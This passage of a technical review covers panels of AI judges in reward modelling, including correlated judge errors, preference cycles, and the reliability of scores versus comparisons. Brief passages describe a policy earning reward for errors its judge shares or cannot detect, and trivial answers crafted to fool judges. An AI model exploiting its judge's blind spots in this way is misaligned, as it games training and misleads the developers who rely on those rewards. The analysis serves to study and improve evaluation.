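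Where raters differ in their values, a developer may want to know what share of people would choose each label rather than which label is right. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the share of 32 AI judges that chose each label with the share among a hundred people. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would give an equally good estimate. The 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI, 3.4 on AlphaNLI and 1.5 on a separate test of whether online comments were toxic. By Kohli's measure, the judges had about two effective votes on each of the first three tasks.

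The appropriate count therefore depends on what it will be used for. A third measure, of how much the judges' departures from human opinion varied, gave between 4.2 and 6.5 for the same panels. But a varied panel can still be far from human opinion on average, so the lower figures are more relevant to a developer who wants the judges to stand in for people.

### Panels against single judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) was an influential early argument for panels of AI judges. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues replaced GPT-4, the usual judge at the time, with three smaller models from different companies: GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R. The judges compared answers to factual questions with a reference answer. On three datasets, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 and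 cost more than seven times as much. The panel also showed less bias towards models from its members' own families.

GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task, though. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on the first dataset from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel beat its own best member by 0.014 and 0.004 on two datasets and trailed it by 0.006 on the third, which is consistent with Kohli's results. A panel protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, but it won't necessarily score higher than that judge.

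Later results show that a panel whose members share mistakes can do better or worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations for online shopping data that had only 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every member. Voting is most likely to hurt when one member is much better than the rest, because the others can outvote it with their shared mistakes.

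### Better models share more of their errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% from guessing. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

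In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. Faulty answer keys could explain part of it, since good models will all be marked wrong when the key is wrong. Better judges share a larger proportion of their errors but make fewer of them, so the trend doesn't mean they are worse to have on a panel.

A judge can also be too lenient towards a model that resembles it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge accepts a mistake as correct when it would have made the same one. In training, the policy can then earn a high reward for the errors its judge cannot detect. The risk should be greatest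 when the policy judges itself, as DeepSeek-V4 did on tasks that are hard to check, although neither study tested that case.

### Errors that depend on the truth

A judge that screens answers can accept a bad one or reject a good one, and the judges on a panel may share one kind of error more than the other. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured both kinds using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models checked factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers that might repeat a popular misconception.

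In their model, each judge votes according to a hidden score, part of which is common to all the judges. Let ρ be the common share of the score's variance. If each judge is right with probability p, which is above one half, an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For open models from different families, ρ averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Suppose p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.60. A single judge is wrong 20% of the time, and an infinite majority is still wrong 14% of the time. (These values correspond to a φ of about 0.37, close to Kohli's figure.) Asking one model the same question several times is worse still. The median ρ between repeated samples was 1.00, so taking the majority of three samples gained almost nothing.

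Requiring unanimous approval also gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose five judges each accept a bad answer a quarter of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would accept it about once in a thousand cases. With ρ at 0.60, all five accept it about 5% of the time. Although the two averages were similar, the errors of individual pairs of models could overlap much more on bad items than on good ones, or the reverse. If a panel's errors overlap more on bad items, its unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality.

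Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, studied this kind of false consensus about facts. They took true claims, altered a number or a name in each, and asked three small models to judge them without looking anything up. The correlation between the models' missed errors was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. Among altered claims that a stronger model could catch, the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with a wrong number and 3.1% of those with a wrong name, which is 3 and 18 times the rate expected from independent errors, respectively. A common safeguard sends an item for further checking when the judges disagree, but it can't catch any of these cases.

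Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests models on pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test could prove, without labels, that at least 11% were. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

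### Choosing judges for diversity

Drawing a panel's members from different companies does little to make the panel more independent. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

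Gorbett and colleagues show why lower correlation may not help much. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the raters' errors, not between hidden scores. If two raters each err 25% of the time and ρ is 0.36, both are wrong 13% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 11%, whereas keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 20% lowers it to just under 10%. In tests on 15 open models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgements, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

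Choosing judges by their measured errors works better than choosing by company. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy, but they repeated fewer of the others' mistakes. The best replacements made the panel's majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and its errors 25% to 56% more varied. The gain in accuracy is small, and choosing and scoring a panel on the same items tends to exaggerate it. A developer also needs correct labels to measure the judges' errors.

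### Modelling the shared causes

If judges err together because they all like long answers, a developer could try to estimate that preference and subtract it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this without needing known correct answers. It assumes that judges' scores reflect an answer's quality, a few hidden influences that many judges share, and some direct links between particular judges. It estimates these from the pattern of correlations between the scores, then weights the judges by how strongly they respond to quality.

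They tested it with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On six datasets of scores, the method had a lower average error than every other rule they tried. Its largest gain over a majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, but averaging the scores achieved most of that gain, and the method improved on averaging by 9%. For yes-or-no judgements and preferences, they tried two versions on six datasets. One beat the majority vote on all six, by 3 to 21 percentage points, while the other did worse than the majority vote on three.

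The method also helped against answers designed to fool judges. A majority accepted a lone semicolon as an answer 44% of the time, and the method reduced this to zero. It reduced the rate for the single word "Solution" only from 56% to 37%.

These gains are larger than any Kohli obtained from reweighting. Kohli argues that methods of this kind face the same limit, but didn't test one. The two studies also used different judges. Zhao and colleagues used small models, which leave more room for improvement. They mainly compared their method with other aggregation rules rather than with the best single judge.

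The method's weak point is that, by default, it assumes the strongest shared influence on the judges is quality. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, it will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges that favour length most. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking this assumption against a small set of human ratings.

### Checking against sources

When an answer makes factual claims, a developer can give the judges a trusted reference to check them against. Zhou and Lin took every claim that a majority of their panel had accepted and asked the same judges to compare it with such a reference. The share of false claims accepted fell from 42.7% to zero for altered numbers, and from 11.9% to zero for altered names. The conditions were ideal, however, because the references directly contradicted the altered claims.

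When judges of scientific claims had a crude search tool instead of trusted references, the share of false claims they accepted still fell from 21% to about 2%. But the share of true claims they accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%, because the search often failed to find the right evidence. Even with good references, the judges' remaining errors on these claims were correlated.

References can also mislead. In a control test where the false claims contradicted themselves, the judges' majority accepted only 1.3% of them without a reference, but 13.8% when the judges compared every claim with one. References are also of limited use for judging advice, because a reference can show what a care home costs but not whether a father's needs should come before a job.

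### Adding human raters

Adding people to a panel of models could help even if they were no more accurate than the models, provided that they made different mistakes. Suppose a developer adds three people to Kohli's nine judges. Assume that all twelve are equally accurate, and that the people's errors correlate with each other at φ = 0.12 but not with the models' errors. With the best weights, the panel's effective number is the sum of the two groups' effective numbers, 2.18 + 2.42 = 4.6. Adding three more models of the same kind instead would raise it only from 2.18 to 2.26.

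The effective number of votes depends on their weights, and is only 3.5 if all twelve count equally, because the nine overlapping votes outweigh the other three. The assumption that people and models make unrelated mistakes is also optimistic, since models learn from human writing and often from human judgements. For example, a fluent explanation that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun might persuade both.

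None of these studies tested a mixed panel, and Kohli lists it as an open question. Lambert estimates that human judgements cost at least a hundred times as much as AI ones, so a developer would also have to choose which items people judge. Sending people only the items on which the models disagree would miss every mistake the models make unanimously, so people would also have to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

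## How often do rater preferences form cycles?

The main argument for dropping the reward model is that no set of rewards can reproduce a Condorcet cycle. How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur and how large the majorities in them are.

### What random rankings predict

Suppose three raters each rank three answers at random. There are 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations, and the majorities form a cycle in 12 of them. In six of these, the raters hold the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B between them, and in the other six they hold the reverse of those rankings. The chance of a cycle is therefore 1/18, or about 5.6%. With a very large number of raters, it rises to 8.8%.

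A cycle becomes more likely as the number of answers grows. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate triples, which are independent under random rankings. The chance of a cycle somewhere is then at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%. The true figure is much higher, because thirty answers contain 4,060 triples. With 300 answers, the same calculation gives at least 99.7%.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that with three or more raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They also show that, if there are no ties, checking every set of three answers is enough to detect whether a cycle exists, because any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C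 beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

Random rankings exaggerate real disagreement because they assume raters are as likely to prefer gibberish as a careful answer. Liu and colleagues accept that this assumption can be unrealistic and extend their theorem to raters who tend to favour some answers. In the extended model, each answer has a weight. A rater fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing among the remaining answers with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle still becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

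However, this second theorem applies to a panel of fixed size, and the population it is drawn from has no cycles. Under this model, the share of the population that prefers answer i to answer j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). That is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of log λ, so one score per answer fits the population perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel doesn't match the population exactly. If three answers have weights of 4, 2 and 1, for instance, a panel of three raters produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, less than half the rate for random rankings, and the rate falls towards zero as the panel grows.

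### AI judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three chatbots at a time on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four results. Strict cycles occurred on 0.25% to 2.9% of instructions, depending on the trio, and were most common when the three chatbots were about equally good. The range rose to 4.0% to 8.5% when the researchers treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties and also counted looser inconsistencies, such as A beating B and B beating C while A only ties with C.

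Nearly all the strict cycles involved a verdict that depended on the order of the answers. The table gives the results for the closest trio under four versions of the judge's prompt.

| Instructions to the judge | Prompts with the same verdicts in both orders | Cycles among these | Cycles among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict only | 217 | 1 | 22 |
| Use a checklist | 227 | 0 | 23 |
| Reason first | 301 | 1 | 46 |
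| Reason first and use a checklist | 268 | 5 | 47 |

With the simplest prompt, only one of the 217 stable cases was a cycle. Position bias can't fully explain the other cycles, because a judge is most easily swayed by order when two answers are nearly tied. Asking the judge to reason first made its verdicts less dependent on order but doubled the number of cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports more cycles when the judge writes out its reasoning, even though reasoning made the judge more accurate.

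A judge can also avoid cycles because it has a fixed bias. One that always picks the longer answer, for example, never produces a cycle. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, changed at least one verdict when the answers switched order on over 96% of instructions, yet it produced strict cycles on at most 2.0%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases decided the outcome after averaging cancelled the position bias.

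The cycles on single instructions also disappeared when the researchers averaged over all instructions. Among 20 chatbots, no three formed a cycle in overall win rates, but a cycle appeared when the researchers used a single comparison in a random order for each pair.

### Cycles per triple and cycles per document

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) studied four AI judges on 30 news articles, each with eight summaries. The judges compared every pair of summaries on four criteria, such as coherence and fluency. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples of summaries formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. But 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, and Gupta and Kumar warn that the low average hides widespread inconsistency.

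Much of the difference between the two figures comes from the number of triples per article. Eight summaries contain 56 triples, so if 0.8% of triples are cyclic and the cycles are spread at random, about 36% of articles will have at least one. The judge with this rate, on coherence, had cycles in 33% of articles. The judge with the highest rate, 4.1%, would have had cycles in about 90% of articles if they were spread at random, but had them in only half. Its cycles were concentrated, and one article had 17 cyclic triples, close to the maximum of 20 that eight summaries allow.

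A single verdict can create many cycles, so a concentration of cycles doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is very inconsistent. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, that verdict creates six cycles, one with each summary in between. Gupta and Kumar don't report swapping the order in which the summaries were shown, so position bias may account for some of the verdicts that create cycles.

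They also tested whether removing the cycles helped. For each judge, they found the ranking that overruled the fewest verdicts, which is Condorcet's remedy, and compared it with a human ranking of the eight summarising systems on coherence. Compared with a ranking by simple win rates, it agreed with the human ranking on one more of the 28 pairs for one judge, one fewer for another, and the same number for the other two. The cycles behaved like scattered errors, and ignoring them did not make the scores measurably worse.

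Other published rates are very different, partly because studies measure different things. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) notes that some count cyclic triples, some count inconsistencies in larger subsets, and others count groups of answers linked by chains of verdicts. The last measure can give high figures. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ELSPR* that 68% of the answers judged by the model Qwen2.5-Max belonged to such a group. They treat a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie, and a tie links two answers in both directions. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently but ties the first with the last, all seven belong to the group, although only five of the 35 triples are inconsistent.

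Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller judge on data from which they had removed the verdicts responsible for inconsistency. Its rate on their measure was 50.5%, compared with 64% for a judge trained on the unfiltered data, but its agreement with human raters was only 0.6% higher.

### Cycles that don't average out

If every inconsistency came from a near-tie or a slip, repeating the questions would remove it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this by asking seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four domains: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They varied the wording and the order, and sampled each comparison repeatedly.

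Their test also detects inconsistencies that aren't cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, any statistical model with one score per item and independent noise implies that A beats C at least 70% of the time. A figure of 65% would violate this without creating a cycle. Nearly all the models tested had larger violations than noise around one ranking could explain, and violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

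Some of these violations were real cycles. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored the old woman over the athlete. Other violations came from factual mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes ranked Denver third by population among the 50 cities and sometimes 41st, and comparisons involving Denver were inconsistent more than twice as often as average.

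Chawla and colleagues explain the pattern by treating each model as a mixture of several consistent rankings. In most of their tests, this mixture predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did. A developer should respond to the two examples differently. The moral choices might reflect several defensible views in the training data, which a single score would obscure. The choices about Denver are errors, and a pairwise preference model trained on them would reproduce those errors more accurately than a reward model would.

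### Human raters

No one appears to have published a rate of majority cycles among human raters comparing chatbot answers. Measuring this rate takes more labels than most datasets contain. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 69% prefer A to C. A reward model can fit these shares exactly. If a different rater labels each pair, the three labels will still form a cycle 22% of the time. Even with 25 separate raters for each pair, the majorities will form a cycle about 4% of the time, which is higher than the rate Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo.

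The way developers build datasets can also hide cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but nearly all come from a collection that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. Since the preferred comment always has the higher score, these labels can't form a cycle. For the *Skywork-Reward-V2* reward models (2025), developers corrected or gave less weight to labels whose cycles contradicted a reward model they trusted. This may produce better training data, but it removes the evidence of how often the original labels conflicted.

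The closest measurements concern images and video. In *TasteRoute* (2026), three people judged sets of AI-generated videos, and majorities formed cycles in 7% of the sets. In *TASTE* (2026), designers judged AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, with 80 cases for each. On all nine, cycles were no more common than the 21.1% expected from random rankings, and on four they were significantly less common.

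*TASTE* interprets the low rates as evidence of a weak shared taste and against rival factions. The first inference is reasonable, but the second is too strong, because a low cycle rate is compatible with deep disagreement about values. Two factions with opposite rankings never produce a cycle, since the larger one wins every comparison. For example, Chawla and colleagues' analysis of human answers to the moral dilemmas attributes 59% of choices to a group that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protects doctors and executives. If everyone in the larger group followed a single strict ranking, majority votes would reproduce it exactly, however strongly the others objected.

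Elections provide much more data, but on a different kind of choice. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, but in only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting site. A vote can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie for first place rather than a cycle, and such ties are more likely in small groups. Political candidates tend to be few and well known, and parties may sort them along one main dimension. A chatbot's answers about a father with dementia can differ in frankness, length, warmth and moral emphasis at once.

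### When a richer representation exposes a cycle

A reward model scores a numerical representation of each answer rather than its text, so it must give the same reward to two answers with the same representation. The amount of detail in the representation therefore affects which cycles the model encounters.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Jing Dong, Yaoliang Yu and Pascal Poupart split a reward model's loss to show this. For each pair of answers, let s be the share of raters who prefer the first, and q the share that the rewards predict. Let s̃ be the average of s over all the pairs that the representation can't distinguish from this one. The amount by which the loss exceeds the lowest possible is then exactly

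excess loss = average KL(s, s̃) + average KL(s̃, q).

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information that the representation discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the rewards fit the information that remains.

One example uses three answers with two yes-or-no features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

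Suppose the representation keeps only the first feature. A and C then have the same representation, so the model must predict an even split between them, although two-thirds of raters prefer C. B gets two-thirds of the votes against C and one-third against A, so it averages one half against the merged answer. Equal rewards fit these ties perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and all of the excess loss, 0.057 per comparison, is embedding loss.

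With both features, the model can distinguish all three answers, and the embedding loss is zero. But it must now fit the same two-thirds cycle as in the first such example. An exact fit would require the reward gaps around the cycle to add up to 3 log 2, although they always add up to zero. The best fit is again three equal rewards, with an agreement cost of 0.057.

The extra feature moved the loss from one term to the other without changing the total. More generally, Dong and colleagues prove that refining a representation never increases the embedding loss, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises with the number of strong cycles the representation reveals. A cycle is strong if every majority in it exceeds one half by a set margin.

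They conclude that the richest representation may not be the best, but their theorem doesn't establish this for rewards that fit the comparisons as well as possible. A model that can distinguish more answers can still give them the same rewards as a coarser model would, so its lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons is no higher. Refinement can reveal existing conflicts between raters but doesn't create new ones.

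Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on joke ratings, rankings of sushi types, and human judgements of chatbot replies from MT-Bench. They represented each item with a pretrained text encoder and varied how many dimensions the reward model could use. With more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost grew, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number. If each finer representation preserves every distinction in the coarser one, as their theory assumes, any rise in the total after that point must come from imperfectly fitted rewards.

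The experiments also don't show that cycles are common, because the loss of agreement includes cases where the fitted rewards don't match the raters' preferences even though there is no cycle. The preferences of the five raters in the earlier example form no cycle, yet the fitted rewards predict that 42% of them prefer A to B when 60% do. Dong and colleagues don't report how often cycles occurred in the three datasets.

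### What rate would affect training

A cycle harms a strongly optimised policy only if it involves the answers the policy would otherwise write. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but a fourth beats all of them. The fourth also has the highest Borda score, so a reward model would rank it first and the cycle below it would do no harm. Even if three raters rank n answers at random, the chance that one answer beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√n, much more slowly than the chance of avoiding cycles.

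The size of the majorities also matters. Suppose the best answers to a prompt form a cycle with two-thirds majorities. A policy that always writes one of them gets 33% of the votes against a rival that writes the answer that beats it, while a maximal lottery gets at least 50% against any rival. Using a single score therefore loses up to 17 percentage points of the vote on that prompt. If 3% of prompts are like this, the average loss across all prompts is at most half a point.

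The standard error of a win rate measured on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is about 1.8 points. Strong cycles among the leading answers would have to affect more than one prompt in ten to lower a win rate by that much. If the majorities in the cycles were only 51%, cycles would lower it by at most one point, even if they occurred on every prompt.

The measured rates for AI judges don't translate directly into this threshold. Nemotron 3 Nano generates 16 answers to each prompt, which form 560 triples, so a 1% rate would mean an average of five or six cyclic triples per prompt. Most of these could be near-ties or involve answers that the policy will soon stop generating. A developer would learn more by measuring how often the sampled answers include no Condorcet winner and how much the answer with the highest reward loses by against its strongest rival.

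Even a strong cycle may matter little to users if they would be content with any of the answers. *TasteRoute* describes one set of videos for which the three judges' preferences formed a cycle and each judge had a different favourite, but all three found every video acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each, and on 79.4% of them at least two annotators accepted more than one of the responses.

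Strong cycles seem most likely on contested questions, where answers of similar quality can still divide people sharply, but human data are missing for those questions. Even a low rate there would not answer the objection that a reward model can contradict the majority when there is no cycle. The five raters' preferences form no cycle, yet the reward model scores B above the majority's choice. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

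## Are comparisons or scores more reliable in practice?

Every aggregation rule depends on the judgements that go into it, so it matters whether raters report their views more reliably as comparisons or as scores. "Reliable" can mean several things:

- **Agreement:** two raters give the same verdict on the same answers.
- **Repeatability:** one rater gives the same verdict twice.
- **Resistance:** irrelevant features, such as a confident tone, don't change the verdict.
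- **Discrimination:** the verdict separates answers that differ only slightly in quality.
- **Usefulness:** a policy trained on the verdicts improves.

These criteria can conflict. A judge that gave every answer 5 out of 10 would have perfect agreement, repeatability and resistance, but its scores would be useless for training.

Common tests of AI judges can also mislead. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that measures of agreement, position bias and cycles depend mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where inconsistency is normal and barely affects a ranking. In a simulation and on two collections of texts rated by people, these measures correlated only weakly with how well a judge's ranking matched the true ranking. Random errors on close pairs should do little harm in training either, since both answers are about equally good. A consistent preference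 for confident answers is more dangerous because it repeatedly pushes the policy in the same direction.

Rating formats differ in whether the rater sees one answer or two, and in whether the rater replies with a choice or a number. The judge for Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, sees two answers but gives each a score. Many experiments change both at once, so they can't show which change made the difference.

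### Human raters

Psychologists have used paired comparisons since Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s. The traditional argument for them is that a rater doesn't have to use a scale consistently. A lenient rater and a strict one can agree that one answer is better even if they would never give it the same score. The argument for scores is that anyone can turn two of them into a comparison by checking which is higher, so asking only for the comparison seems to throw information away.

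*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) compared the two methods on seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to enter a number for each item or to pick the item with the higher number from each pair. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

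| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
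| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People made fewer errors on every task when they compared items than when they scored them, so they apparently don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. But the advantage was small for the taglines and the search results, the two tasks most like judging a chatbot. Neither task had a right answer, so "error" in those two means disagreement between people. The times are for whole tasks, and people who saw the items in pairs may have had fewer responses to enter. Chatbot answers also take much longer to read than taglines, and a comparison requires reading two. Whitfill and Slocum's raters saw two answers whether they were choosing one or naming an amount, and naming an amount took only slightly longer.

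Scores and comparisons can also contradict each other. Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover found that preferences inferred from ratings were inconsistent with those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI raters (cited in Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025). This shows that the format affects the result, but not which format is right. Recent experiments on formats have mostly used AI judges, so there is still little evidence from people rating chatbot answers.

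### When comparing should beat scoring

Shah and colleagues also analysed the choice mathematically. Suppose each of d answers has a true quality between −B and B. A score equals the quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the rater picks the first answer if the quality gap plus noise with standard deviation σ_o is positive. This is Thurstone's model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. With n scores spread evenly over the answers, the lowest achievable squared error per answer, in the worst case, is

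dσ_c²/n.

With n comparisons spread evenly over the pairs, it lies between

0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), and Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

All three expressions depend on n and d in the same way, so collecting more judgements doesn't change which format is better once there are enough of them for the theorem to apply. The follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), also concludes that the choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of quality. But the bounds are too loose to settle most real cases. Since κ is at most 1/4, σ_c must be at least nine times σ_o for the theorem to guarantee that comparing is better, and σ_o must be at least 70 times σ_c for it to guarantee that scoring is better.

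A simpler case gives a sharper threshold. Suppose raters want to estimate the gap between two answers of nearly equal quality, and have time for n readings in total. If they score each answer n/2 times, the estimated gap has a variance of 4σ_c²/n. If they make n/2 comparisons instead, the variance is πσ_o²/n, because a choice between two close answers contains 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a direct measurement of the gap with the same noise. Comparing is more precise if σ_o is below 1.13σ_c. A rater who silently scored both answers and subtracted would have σ_o = 1.41σ_c, so scoring would be more precise.

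Comparing is therefore worth the extra reading only if seeing two answers together removes a fair amount of noise. It clearly did for the distances between cities. For the taglines, if every pair was equally hard, the error rates suggest that σ_o was roughly 1.3σ_c, which would favour scoring. Comparisons also become less informative as the gap in quality between the answers grows. If 99% of raters prefer one answer, a few more votes won't help much to show whether it is much better or vastly better.

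Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few judgements in both formats on items with known answers and measuring the noise. This works well for checking facts but is harder to do when raters are judging advice or essays.

### Ties that hide real differences

*Who can we trust?* (2026) summarises the usual view that AI judges' comparisons are more stable than their scores and closer to human judgement. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites one such result, on the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Comparisons by ChatGPT-3.5 correlated with the true difficulty at 0.404, against 0.183 for separate estimates.

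Ties explain much of the advantage. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and the model used only about 20 different values. The same model then compared 7,000 pairs of answers directly, with ties allowed.

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with reference labels, excluding ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
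| Share of the possible improvement over a random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5's scores tied but the reference labels did not, its comparisons nearly always favored one answer, and 78.5% of those verdicts were correct. The comparisons evidently captured differences that the scores missed. But the reference labels are also scores, which came with the dataset, and 500 of the pairs were easy to judge because they included a deliberately bad answer. Landesberg also warns that comparisons don't always help as much when the task is to pick the best of four answers.

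Scores from a badly used scale are sometimes easy to correct. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), AI judges' comparisons of papers matched human scores better than their separate ratings did, but recalibration removed this advantage. The judges had ordered the papers about equally well in both formats but had misplaced their ratings on the scale. However, recalibration can't separate answers with identical scores.

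### Choices that follow the tone

Tripathi and colleagues found the opposite weakness in comparisons. They recorded which answer an AI judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. They then told another model to make the losing answer more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering without changing any facts. If the judge preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip. Across four open models, the judges flipped about 35% of the time when comparing and 9% when scoring from 1 to 7.

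A second test used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check. When two answers followed the rules equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85–93% of the time. When asked to compare the two answers directly, the judges declared a tie only 2–7% of the time, although their instructions allowed ties.

Scores may look robust here because they are coarse. Suppose a judge estimates answer A at 5.3 and answer B at 5.1, and rounds its scores to whole numbers. If an assertive rewrite raises B to 5.4, a comparison now favours B, but both scores are still 5. Over thousands of answers, though, the bias shows up in the average. If the estimates are spread evenly between whole numbers, a boost of 0.3 pushes 30% of assertive answers up to the next score, which raises their average reward by 0.3. A low flip rate therefore doesn't prove that a policy trained on scores would learn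 to ignore tone.

The high rate of equal scores on the formatting test is also weak evidence of robustness. Answers that followed every rule probably scored close to 7 already, which left little room for a confident tone to raise their scores. Tripathi and colleagues avoided this problem in a third test, which compared a correct answer with an assertive one that broke between one and three rules. When the assertive answer broke one or two rules, the tone made the judges much less accurate at comparing the answers but barely changed how accurately their scores ranked them. This suggests that scoring offers some protection, at least against clear and checkable faults.

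Landesberg's judge and those of Tripathi and colleagues often gave two answers the same score but rarely declared a tie when comparing them. Ties were correct on the formatting test, because the answers were designed to be equally good, but harmful in Landesberg's data, where one answer was usually better.

### The question matters as much as the format

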